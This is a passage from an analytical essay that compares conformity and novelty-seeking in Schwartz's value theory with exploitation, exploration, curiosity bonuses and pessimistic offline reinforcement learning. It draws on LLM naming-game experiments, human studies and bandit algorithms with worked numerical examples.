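Another experiment used options that didn't differ in quality. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a large language model play a naming game. Each round paired two agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw the results of their last five rounds but weren't told that they belonged to a larger population.

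Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by the population's fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Unlike a bandit problem, this game had no best option to find, because a letter was worth choosing only if the next partner was likely to choose it too.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 had no significant preference at first. After a match, they repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch, they switched 97.3% of the time. By their third round, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and populations came to favour it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias because it emerged during play among agents that had shown no bias when tested alone.

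Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly the agents held to a convention by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, committed agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, so it represents a single agent. The researchers cite experiments with people that suggest a threshold of about 25%.

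The payoffs alone can't explain the lowest figure. Both letters had the same payoff, so an agent that knew how many others used each one should have switched only after more than half of them had. The models' acquired bias toward one letter must be much of the reason the figure was so low. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

Agents also deviated from the weaker convention more readily than from the stronger one. The same model could therefore look exploratory or conformist depending on which convention its population had reached. If people are similar, it may be hard to infer how conformist someone is from how firmly they keep one custom.

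Critics doubt that the agreement was spontaneous. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and correctly identified the best move after a match as repeating it, though they were less accurate at predicting the game's final outcome. The agreement may therefore have come from material about such games in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the game's rules made agents keep the last matching letter, which makes further matches more likely.

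In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that different pairs can match on different letters, so the population would never agree if every agent kept its first successful letter. They also asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. Committed agents were able to overturn an established letter, which shouldn't have been possible if the models were following a memorised script.

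The reply responds well to the idea that the models had memorised the outcome. It less clearly rules out help from training, since a model can learn from textbooks that it should adapt to its partner. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models an emerging but still unreliable method, citing evidence of inconsistent and biased behaviour. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

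For the comparison with exploitation, the problem the agents solved matters more than the origin of their skill. They needed to predict a partner, which they could do without caring whether the partner was pleased. The experiment therefore models the spread of a convention well, but it is a poor model of the wish not to upset people.

### Following others into something new

Conformity can make people explore more, whereas a kind of exploitation should make them explore less. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) studied people who face a safe option and a risky one that pays more on average. A learner who is unlucky with the risky option tends to give it up too soon, which is known as the hot stove effect. They asked whether seeing what others chose, but not what they earned, would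 make this worse.

Researchers usually model such influence by mixing two tendencies. In the formula that *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* gives, the chance that a person chooses an option is

(1 − *σ*) × (chance based on own experience) + *σ* × (chance based on others' choices),

where *σ* is the weight on others' choices. Conformity is thus a separate quantity from how strongly a person favours the option with the best results so far. Someone can be high in both or low in both.

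Suppose that after a bad result, a woman deciding alone would choose the safe option 90% of the time, and that 70% of her group are choosing it. If she gives the group's choices a weight of 0.25 and copies them in proportion to their numbers, she will choose the safe option 85% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7). Copying the group raises her chance of trying the risky option again from 10% to 15%, even though most of the group chooses the safe one.

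This happens because the group is less one-sided than she is, and it can happen even if she exaggerates the majority. If she squares the two shares before comparing them, the 70% majority counts as about 84%, still below her own 90%. As more people return to the risky option, some do well and stay, which encourages others. Once most of the group has moved, conformity keeps them there. But if people copy too heavily, the group can get stuck with the worse option.

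Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested this online with 585 people, 185 playing alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. In three of the four tasks, a risky option was the best choice. On average, participants gave others' choices fairly little weight, between about 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the task. Within the groups, people who gave others' choices more weight took more risks in every task, including the one where the risky option wasn't the best choice. But few groups switched completely to the risky option, probably because people copied so little.

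The evidence supports the mechanism better than it supports any claim about people with conservation values. Payoffs didn't depend on what others did, nobody pressured anyone to agree, and the researchers estimated copying from choices instead of asking about values. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier suggest that their model could also apply to people who conform to be accepted, because it describes how others affect choices whatever the motive.

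If they are right, how much a conformist explores depends largely on the people around him. That fits Schwartz's view that conformity responds to current expectations, but not a general preference for the option with the best record.

### Are other people's reactions just part of the reward?

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and say that we have described the reward too narrowly. Suppose an office worker would get a reward of 3 from wearing jeans and 2 from wearing a suit, but jeans bring disapproving looks that reduce that reward by 2. Jeans are then worth 1, so an exploiter wears the suit. On this view, conforming is exploitation in a game with several players.

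This reply has respectable support. *Norms as Equilibria* describes adding "social preferences" as the natural way for rational choice theory to deal with choices that seem to go against a person's preferences. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against his own preferences and other people's, and those people are likely to reproach or distrust him. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* goes further and proposes that much enforcement comes from general learning processes. People like what is familiar, so they are friendlier to those who behave in familiar ways.

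Some people do treat norms as burdens to avoid. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. They evidently knew the norms of sharing and arranged their lives to escape them. An exploiter who saw the norm only as a penalty would do the same, but someone who cared about meeting other people's expectations probably wouldn't.

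If people conformed only to avoid sanctions, they should stop when nobody can see them. Deutsch and Gerard found that errors fell from 7.08 face to face to 5.92 behind partitions, but did not disappear. Some students didn't realise that their answers were anonymous, though, and some of the remaining errors could have come from students treating the others' answers as information. Bicchieri writes that people sometimes obey norms without an obvious incentive or any commitment to what the norm stands for. She thinks they often do so automatically, because something in the situation brings the norm to mind.

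Communication also seems to matter. *Punish and Voice* (2013) reports an experiment in which people could contribute to a common fund and punish those who didn't. Punishment increased cooperation more when people could also send messages about the norm. This suggests that fines don't work only by lowering the reward for selfishness, although an exploiter might also use the messages to learn what would bring a fine next time.

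*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests telling these motives apart by measuring how much compliance changes when outside rewards change. For instance, the office worker might start working from home. If he goes back to jeans at once, he wore the suit for his colleagues' reactions. If he still wears it when nobody will see him, he may have come to value the rule itself, though it could also be habit.

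On this reply, conforming can still be a sensible way to seek reward. Unlike a one-player bandit model, it can explain why the Saturday trader stays put, why Köster and colleagues' agents leave a harmless berry alone, and why people abandon a convention quickly once enough others have.

But counting approval as a reward gives up most of what made exploitation an attractive comparison. The original contrast was between using what one knows and finding out more. In the village market, a trader who knows everything about both days is still bound by the convention. Counting approval also makes exploitation fit a skydiver who wants her friends' admiration just as well as it fits the man in the suit.

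The reply also leaves out what separates a conformist from anyone else. A colleague who loses only 0.5 from the same disapproving looks would wear jeans, and he would be exploiting just as much as the conformist does.

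## Is novelty an end for people and only a means for learning machines?

If conservation is like exploitation, openness to change should be like exploration. But a learning machine normally explores to get more reward later, while a person may want novelty even if nothing comes of it. In philosophers' terms, novelty may be a terminal value for people (valued for its own sake) but an instrumental value for machines (valued for what it leads to). If so, the comparison also has a problem at the openness-to-change end of Schwartz's axis.

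### What information is worth

In the earlier example with two slot machines, one always pays 0.60 and the other pays either 0.90 or 0.10, with equal chances. Suppose a stranger knows which it is and offers to sell the gambler the answer. With one play left, she should pay at most 0.15, because half the time the answer lets her earn 0.90 instead of 0.60. With two or more plays left, she should pay up to 0.25, because if she found out for herself by playing the unknown machine once, she would earn 0.25 less on average than if she had known from the start.

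Learning what the unknown machine pays is worth nothing to a player after her last play. It is also worth nothing if that machine can pay only 0.50 or 0.10, because she would choose the old machine either way, however many plays she had left. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett et al., 2016) calls a theory instrumental if it values information only for improving later choices. On such a theory, paying a clairvoyant $100 to reveal whether stock prices will rise is worthwhile only if the client expects to make more than $100 from knowing.

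### A bonus that shrinks

Most learners don't know the possible payouts in advance, so they need a general rule for when to try something uncertain. A standard one is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analyse in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The learner tries every option once and from then on chooses the one with the highest score:

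average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *s*)

Here *t* is the total number of plays so far, *s* is the number of times the learner has tried this option, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the average as the exploitation part of the score and the second term as the exploration part. The second term is a more careful version of the margin in the table of four options. Its size for different *t* and *s* is shown below.

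| Times the learner has tried the option | Bonus after 10,000 plays in total | Bonus after 1,000,000 plays in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Like that margin, the bonus shrinks as the learner tries an option more often. But it also grows very slowly while an option goes untried, so UCB1 never stops trying any option completely, though it tries bad ones less and less often. If one machine pays 0.2 less than the best one on average, Auer and colleagues' proof implies that UCB1 will play it at most about 1,850 times in the first 10,000 plays (18%) and about 2,770 times in the first million (0.3%).

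*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the bonus as a limit on how far the learner's estimate is likely to be from the truth. The learner keeps going back to an option because its early results there may have been unlucky, not because it has a taste for variety. The bonus affects only the ranking, so a learner that picks an option with an average of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.53 still earns about 0.50, with nothing extra for trying something unusual.

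### A need that comes back

Schwartz derives stimulation values from people's need for variety, which keeps them at a pleasant level of activation, neither bored nor overwhelmed. Like hunger, this need returns after it has been satisfied, so a trip to Portugal doesn't use up a traveller's wish to see new places.

In both theories, an option loses its appeal as it becomes familiar. The theories differ once everything within reach is familiar. The learner that has measured all its machines stays with the best one almost all the time, but the traveller who has seen all of Portugal starts reading about Peru, even if she doubts she will like it as much.

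If she wants novelty itself and knows from experience that foreign trips provide it, she is exploiting when she books another, like the skydiver who keeps going back to the best club. She is relying on what she already knows about going somewhere new, even if she knows nothing about Peru.

### Would a perfect maximiser get bored?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim about this difference in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He accepts that evolution probably gave us boredom because it made our ancestors explore as well as exploit. But he argues that we now want a steady supply of novelty as an end in itself, much as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

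He warns against concluding that every rational agent must therefore get bored sometimes. His example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would put a lot of effort into looking for better methods. As the search turned up fewer and smaller improvements, it would shift effort from searching to production, until it was using the best method it had found over and over. He suggests that aliens without our kind of boredom might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever.

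He counts a change as novelty only if a person learns something new from it, so a game level with slightly different colours is still the same level. He thinks people should be bored by repeating activities that fall between the very basic and the very general, such as playing one level for years. Breathing is too basic to count, and thinking is general enough to contain endless variety.

The argument allows for a curious machine. If there are enough possible methods, the search could take most of the machine's existence, and an observer would see it experimenting constantly. But the argument depends on the best method staying the best and on repeated use not making it less rewarding.

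### Changing machines and fading pleasures

Auer and colleagues note that more general versions of the bandit problem drop the assumption that average rewards stay fixed. Suppose the gambler's first machine still pays 0.60, but her second now has a 1% chance before each play of switching between 0.90 and 0.10. Over a very long game, her best plan is to stay on the second machine while it pays 0.90. When it drops to 0.10, she should go back to the first and check the second about once every 19 plays. This earns her about 0.72 a play, compared with 0.60 if she never checks.

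In a changing world, then, a pure maximiser never settles permanently on one option, but it checks the others for information rather than novelty. If a light on the second machine showed its current payout, the gambler would stop playing it just to check, and would play it only when the light showed 0.90. Looking at the light would not satisfy a person who plays new machines for the thrill of it.

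Fading rewards can also produce variety. Suppose a man gets 10 units of pleasure from curry and 7 from pasta, but half as much from either if he ate it the day before. Curry every day gives him 5 a day after the first, while alternating gives him an average of 8.5. So he alternates, but he isn't exploring, because he already knows exactly how good both dishes are. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly says that interest in strawberries recovers over time, so someone who eats them every six months may not enjoy them less each year.

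Whether this rescues the pure maximiser depends on why the reward fades. A fisherman who moves between two ponds to let the fish recover cares only about fish, and he would stay at one pond if someone kept restocking it. The man with the curry alternates because his own enjoyment fades. If we build that fading into a machine's reward, the machine will seek variety too, but only because we have made variety part of its goal. That does more to support than to undermine Yudkowsky's claim that a taste for novelty has to be among an agent's ends and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

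He is less convincing about people in general. One early commenter objected that many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and that when they do want something new, such as a car, it is often for status. Another contrasted people who can enjoy the same racing game thousands of times with people who always need the latest adventure. Schwartz's theory allows for both, since he expects people to differ in how much they value stimulation. But then a lasting wish for novelty is a stronger end for some people than for others, so we can't simply treat it as the human way of exploring.

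### Paying for useless information

People sometimes make sacrifices for information that can't help them. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept a painful stimulus in return for learning immediately how a coin-flip lottery had turned out. The result was already fixed, so knowing it early couldn't improve their winnings. They were less willing when the pain was stronger, but even then they accepted it in nearly half of the trials. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* lists other sacrifices people have made in such experiments, including money, physical effort and a substantial share of their potential winnings.

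Under an instrumental theory, this information has no value, so the experiments are good evidence that people want some information for its own sake, or at least for how it makes them feel. They are weaker evidence that people want novelty. Someone who wants to know the result of a lottery wants her uncertainty to end, and a person who values security might want that even more than a thrill-seeker does. In the pain study, exploratory questionnaire results suggested that anxious people might seek information more, particularly when the pain was mild. A desire to know could therefore belong at either end of Schwartz's axis.

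Older animal experiments come closer to isolating novelty as a motive. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) review several in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new space. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

Such behaviour could still be a means if the animals had learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. And a signal that has become rewarding because it came before food loses its appeal unless food keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when no food follows.

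### Fifty pictures and four francs

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep looking for novelty when it no longer pays. Participants in Switzerland saw a picture with three discs below it, and clicking a disc took them to another picture. They had to find one of three goal pictures, five times. They knew that the goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not how the pictures were connected.

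Six pictures formed a path to the goals, and two others were traps that sent people back to the start. From the fourth picture on the path, one disc led to one of 50 other pictures, chosen at random. From each of these, one disc led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. Visiting these 50 pictures never brought anyone closer to a goal.

The researchers had everyone reach the same place at the end of the path every time, but varied which goal was there. Of the 57 people whose results they analysed, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After the first round, people in the 2-franc group had good reason to look for something better, while those in the 4-franc group had none because they knew that 4 francs was the most they could get.

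People searched less when they had found a better goal, as a reward maximiser would. The correlation between the value of the goal and the time they spent among the 50 random pictures was about −0.5. Yet some members of the 4-franc group kept visiting those pictures. The 2-franc group also showed no sign of searching less from the second round to the fifth, even though they could in principle have worked out that the random pictures led nowhere.

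The participants probably weren't just lost. Afterwards, they drew maps of how the pictures were connected, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. Modirshanechi and colleagues excluded four people, three of them in the 4-franc group, who seemed inattentive because they had taken more than three times their group's average number of steps. If these people were actually enjoying the pictures, the published results understate how much people explored for no money.

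To find out what attracted people, the researchers fitted learning programs to their choices. One program sought novelty (pictures it had rarely seen), another sought information gain (steps that taught it more about how the pictures were connected), and a third sought surprise (steps with unexpected results). The novelty program fitted best, predicting more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. This matters because a program that seeks information gain eventually stops seeking out the random pictures, while one that seeks novelty doesn't.

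The result also helps to explain an apparent conflict with the bandit studies. The average player in Witte and colleagues' restless bandit avoided unfamiliar machines and earned less as a result, whereas here unfamiliar pictures attracted people even though looking at them earned nothing. Someone could easily dislike the uncertainty about money that comes with a little-known slot machine and still enjoy looking at a new picture, which risks only their time. A bandit task may therefore be a poor measure of the openness Schwartz has in mind.

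But the experiment doesn't settle whether novelty was an end for these people. *Novelty is not surprise* reports an earlier experiment in which novelty seeking also explained people's behaviour best, though there it was a sensible way to find the goal. People may have learned outside the laboratory that going somewhere new usually helps, and kept doing it where it didn't. The researchers say they can't be confident that their program, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, reflects how people think. They also recruited their participants, whose average age was 24, on a university campus and didn't ask them about their values.

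Some evidence suggests that people have novelty bonuses that fade, as a learning machine's do. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that people's choices fitted a model in which an unfamiliar picture starts with a higher estimated reward than a familiar one, and experience gradually replaces that estimate. The bonus was associated with activity in a part of the brain that also responds to rewards, and this activity was greater in people who described themselves as novelty seekers. So people may have both a temporary optimism about new things and a lasting appetite for them.

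### Machines that get a reward for novelty

In the standard bandit problem, novelty is only a means, but engineers often change the problem by adding a "curiosity bonus" to the reward itself. They do this for tasks that give no reward until the machine has completed a long series of correct steps, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from at first. The machine receives this bonus, unlike the one in UCB1, and learns to seek it as it would any other reward.

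A well-known method is random network distillation, from Burda and colleagues' *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two neural networks, programs that turn an input such as an image into a list of numbers. The first has random settings that never change, so it gives each image an arbitrary but fixed code. The second learns to reproduce the codes of the images that the agent sees. The agent's bonus is the second network's error:

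bonus = ‖code from the fixed network − code from the learning network‖²

For example, the fixed network might give a new room the code (3, 1) while the learning network guesses (1, 2). The bonus is the squared error, 2² + 1² = 5. After many visits, the guess might be (2.9, 1.1) and the bonus 0.02. The codes are arbitrary, but the error is a convenient sign of how unfamiliar the room is.

This bonus shrinks with experience too. The signal eventually disappears as the learning network adapts, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) counts as a serious drawback. Burda and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a powerful enough learner might copy the fixed network perfectly on any input. The agent would then get no bonus even in a room it had never entered. A person whose curiosity worked like this would, after visiting enough foreign countries, lose interest even in those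 they hadn't seen.

Other bonuses don't fade, and researchers usually treat this as a fault. In the "noisy television" problem, an agent that gets a bonus for surprise finds a television that shows a random channel each time the agent presses a button. If there are 50 equally likely channels, whichever one appears had only a 2% chance, even after the agent has learned the odds perfectly. Every press is as surprising as the last, so the agent may stay in front of the television and neglect its task.

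Modirshanechi and colleagues designed their 50 random pictures to resemble this problem, and they compare their participants to people who scroll endlessly through short videos. Only some learning programs stop seeking out such pictures, so whether curiosity lasts or fades depends on what the reward measures, not on whether the learner is a person or a machine.

Like the traveller, the agent in front of the television is exploiting the most reliable source of novelty it knows. If people at the open end of Schwartz's axis value novelty for its own sake, they may not be exploring either. The two ends of the axis would then differ more in what people want than in how they pursue it.

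### Why evolution might select curiosity

An engineer who adds a curiosity bonus rewards the machine for novelty, but only as a means of getting it to finish its task. Singh and colleagues argue that the relation between evolution and animals is the same. They distinguish *fitness*, how well an agent does by the standard of the selecting process, from *reward*, what the agent itself learns to pursue. They then searched for the reward that would lead agents to the highest fitness.

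In one experiment, an agent lived for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only when standing in the same place. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent's fitness was the number of worms it ate.

The obvious reward is one point for each worm eaten. But an agent with this reward ate only 1.1 worms on average in its life, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The first agent got stuck because its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before, and the next worm never appeared there.

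The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave a weight of 0.147 to having eaten and 0.989 to doing something the agent hadn't done recently. Agents with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, and they got far more food because the reward favored variety so heavily.

This reward for variety differs from the bonus in UCB1. It equals 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. It is zero if the agent repeats itself at once, 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. The reward for returning to a corridor therefore recovers after the agent has been away for a while, however long the agent has been running. This makes the reward much closer to the need for variety that Schwartz describes than to a learner's uncertainty.

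A second experiment shows why a reward for curiosity may have to last. Agents lived for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. Out of about 54,000 possible rewards, the best one made opening a box slightly rewarding compared with being hungry and doing something else. Agents with this reward kept opening the empty boxes, so they already knew how to get food when it appeared. If their interest had faded as soon as they understood the boxes, they might have stopped long before then.

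These results support Yudkowsky's suggestion that novelty could be an end for us because seeking it once helped our ancestors reproduce. However, they depend on the agents' limitations. The hungry agent in the corridors got stuck because it couldn't remember where it had already looked, and a better-designed one could have searched systematically for the sake of food alone. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of such inner rewards is to compensate for limits like these. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood the world would do best to value only descendants. We don't understand the world that well, which would explain why we evolved to care about food, sex and play directly.

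Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates curiosity from more basic motives. Eating, too, is only a means to reproduction, though a more direct one than play. By this reasoning, caution could also become an end. Where most new things were dangerous, selection might favour animals that simply liked familiar places, even when they had evidence that a particular new place was safe. Such an animal would resemble a person high in conservation values more than an exploiter does, because it would stay put without expecting any further benefit.

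A feeling can also serve as a means even when a person treats it as an end. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps people balance exploring and exploiting, and that seeking information may have become valuable in itself through evolution or during a person's development. On this view, a man who leaves a party because he is bored is balancing exploring and exploiting, although he only wants to be somewhere more interesting.

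### Can a training bonus leave a lasting preference?

If inner rewards can turn a means into an end over generations, a curiosity bonus might do something similar to a machine during training. Engineers typically compute the bonus only while the machine is learning. Whether its influence lasts depends on when they stop using it and whether the machine keeps learning afterwards.

Suppose an agent has learned to expect a reward of 0.6 from a corridor and 0.7 from a side room, but 0.5 of the 0.7 came from a curiosity bonus. If the engineers switch off both the bonus and the learning, the agent will keep choosing the side room for as long as they run it, although the room is worth only 0.2 without the bonus. If they switch off only the bonus, and each visit moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it actually receives, the estimate drops below 0.6 after three visits and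 the agent then prefers the corridor.

Singh and colleagues report a general result of this kind for "shaping rewards", extra rewards that engineers design to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Adding them has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates, and continued learning eventually removes the difference. But curiosity bonuses don't generally leave the best behaviour unchanged, and a machine may stop learning long before it has corrected its estimates.

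Engineers can also keep the two kinds of reward apart. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes an agent whose network has one output for the task reward it expects and another for the novelty reward. In principle, engineers can ignore the second output after training. The paper warns, however, that this output may affect what the network learns, because both outputs share the layers beneath them. Ignoring it later therefore may not undo all the effects of the novelty reward.

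An agent that keeps visiting the side room may simply prefer that room, which used to be new, rather than novelty in general. To want novelty in general, it would have to recognise unfamiliar things after training and choose them because they were unfamiliar. An agent with a memory of where it has been could perhaps learn to do this, but a search found no experiment that tested it directly.

Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could train two groups of agents on the same tasks, one with a curiosity bonus and one without, and then remove the bonus. They would then put both groups in new surroundings and let each agent choose between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one. The agents would have good evidence that the unfamiliar option gave slightly less reward, and neither option would teach them anything useful for later. If the first group still chose the unfamiliar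 option more often, the bonus would have given those agents something like a terminal preference for novelty. The researchers could also let some of the agents keep learning to see how long the preference lasted.

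## Is pessimism in offline reinforcement learning a closer match than exploitation?

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't test an option it is unsure about, as a gambler can by playing a machine again. It receives a fixed record of what others chose and what happened, and must choose a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) before trying anything. Many methods are pessimistic, meaning that they subtract a margin for uncertainty from an option's estimated value. They therefore tend to avoid options with few trials in the record, much as someone high in conservation values might.

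In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain why engineers would want a learner that can't experiment. In medicine, education and online services, the learner's environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately. Experimenting on real patients can do serious harm, especially early on, when the learner knows least. The learner can instead train on a hospital's records of what its doctors already do.

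### Lucky accidents

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses a simple example to show how exploitation, the obvious policy of picking the option with the highest average in the record, can fail. One option is worth 1 on average and another is worth 0, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The record contains 999 trials of the good option and only one of the bad option. About 16% of the time, that single trial gives a result above 1 and the exploiter picks the bad option, and even a million more trials of the good option wouldn't help.

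The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a good option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and several bad ones that give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the record contains one trial each of 20 bad options, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them gave 1, so the exploiter almost certainly chooses a bad one. They prove that exploitation can keep failing this way however long the record is, even when more than 90% of the trials are of the best option.

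*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces these failures to "spurious correlation". Each average is as likely to be too high as too low, but an exploiter picks the option with the highest average, which makes overestimated options more likely to be chosen. The highest average in a record is therefore often an overestimate, particularly if it comes from only a few trials.

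This reverses the hot stove effect, in which only underestimates persist. An offline learner can't correct underestimates or overestimates, and the overestimates do more damage because it acts on them.

### Why pessimism limits the loss

The standard pessimistic rule for bandit problems is the lower confidence bound, or LCB. When results have a standard deviation of 1, the learner chooses the option with the highest score on

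average reward − √(2 ln(4*K*/*δ*) / *n*)

where *K* is the number of options, *n* is the number of times the record shows this option, and *δ* is the risk of error the learner will accept. With two options and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.10 for the option with 999 trials and 3.19 for the option with one. The bad option would need a result of about 4.1 to win, which happens about twice in 100,000 records. The exploiter's chance of error was 16%.

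The general argument for pessimism is short. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, give it in a form that applies to any kind of policy. Let *V* be a policy's true value and *L* a pessimistic estimate that is never higher than *V*. The learner chooses the policy with the highest *L*. Its loss compared with the best policy is

1. *V*(best) − *V*(chosen) = [*V*(best) − *L*(best)] + [*L*(best) − *L*(chosen)] + [*L*(chosen) − *V*(chosen)].
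2. The middle bracket is zero or less because the chosen policy has the highest *L*, and the last bracket is zero or less because *L* never exceeds *V*.
3. So *V*(best) − *V*(chosen) ≤ *V*(best) − *L*(best).

The right-hand side of the last line depends only on how uncertain the learner is about the best policy. In a bandit problem, it is at most twice the best option's margin. If that margin is 0.05, a pessimist loses at most 0.10, no matter how many options did well in the record by luck. An exploiter has no such guarantee, because its loss also depends on its uncertainty about the option it chose, which may have been tried only once.

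The guarantee holds only if the margins are wide enough to cover the actual errors, and it is of little use if the best option is missing from the record. But Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the option the LCB rule picks does nearly as well as any other option that has been tried many times. A family with long experience of three recipes can rely on pessimism to choose a good one of the three, but it won't discover a fourth that way.

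### Looking several steps ahead

Most decisions affect which choices come next. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, accounts for this by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates each action's immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, subtracts a margin, and picks the action with the highest result. It then uses that result to estimate the value of actions at the step before.

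Suppose a driver's record includes many trips on the first stretch of a mountain road, worth 0.4, and on both stretches of a valley road, worth 0.3 and 0.6. Each of these values has a margin of error of 0.05. Only one recorded trip continued past the mountain pass, and that stretch was worth 0.9, with a margin of 0.5. An exploiter takes the mountain road, since 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 beats 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. A pessimist subtracts the margins first, which gives 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75 for the mountain road and 0.25 + 0.55 = 0.80 for the valley road, so it takes the valley road.

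The pessimist thus avoids a stretch of road that its data covers well and that has a higher reward, because of where the road leads. People who resist change often reason this way. A man may have no objection to shops opening on one Sunday in December and still vote against it, because he can't tell what would follow. An exploiter would count the later steps against the first only if it estimated that they would turn out badly on average.

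Jin and colleagues prove that the loss from this algorithm is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy follows. Uncertainty about other paths doesn't affect this bound, just as in the bandit problem. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Li, Shi and colleagues later proved that with finitely many situations and actions, a version of the algorithm needs about as little data as any method could.

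Conservative Q-learning, a popular algorithm from 2020, is pessimistic without counting trials. Its name refers to cautious estimates and has nothing to do with conservation values. While fitting its estimates to the record, it also lowers them for actions that the learner would choose and raises them for actions that appear in the record. In a problem with only one choice to make, this gives

estimate = average reward − *α* × (learner's share / record's share − 1)

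where the learner's share is how often the learner would choose the action, the record's share is how often the action appears in the record, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a common action makes up 90% of the record and averages 0.60, while a rare one makes up 10% and averages 0.70. If the learner would choose each half the time and *α* is 0.1, the estimate for the rare action falls to 0.30 and the estimate for the common one rises to 0.64.

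An option's LCB margin shrinks as its trials accumulate, but this penalty depends only on shares. Unless engineers reduce *α*, the penalty is the same for a record of a million choices as for a record of 100 with the same shares. This matters for the comparison with conservation because the learner keeps penalizing a minority practice however much evidence there is about it.

### Two meanings of "exploit"

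Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimist's penalty is the optimist's exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Optimism and pessimism are therefore opposites, and exploitation, which ignores uncertainty, is the midpoint between them. If openness to change resembles optimism, then conservation, its opposite in Schwartz's theory, should resemble pessimism. An exploiter would be someone who values neither novelty nor familiarity for its own sake. This symmetry seems to be the best structural reason for comparing conservation with pessimism instead of exploitation.

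The symmetry is limited, though, because pessimism works for "drastically different reasons" from optimism, as Li, Shi and colleagues write. An optimistic learner that overrates an option tries it and corrects the estimate. Pessimism provides no such correction, but it limits the harm a mistake can do. The same learner with the same goal should therefore be optimistic when it can experiment and pessimistic when it can't. Schwartz's axis instead describes how people in similar circumstances differ in what they care about.

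Researchers in this field also use "exploit" in a way that seems to align pessimism with exploitation. Jin and colleagues ask how to "maximally exploit the dataset" when exploration is impossible, and argue that pessimism is the way to do it. Rashidinejad and colleagues similarly describe offline learning as exploiting a dataset without exploring. Exploiting here means using recorded experience, which every offline learner does, including an imitator that looks only at which choices are common.

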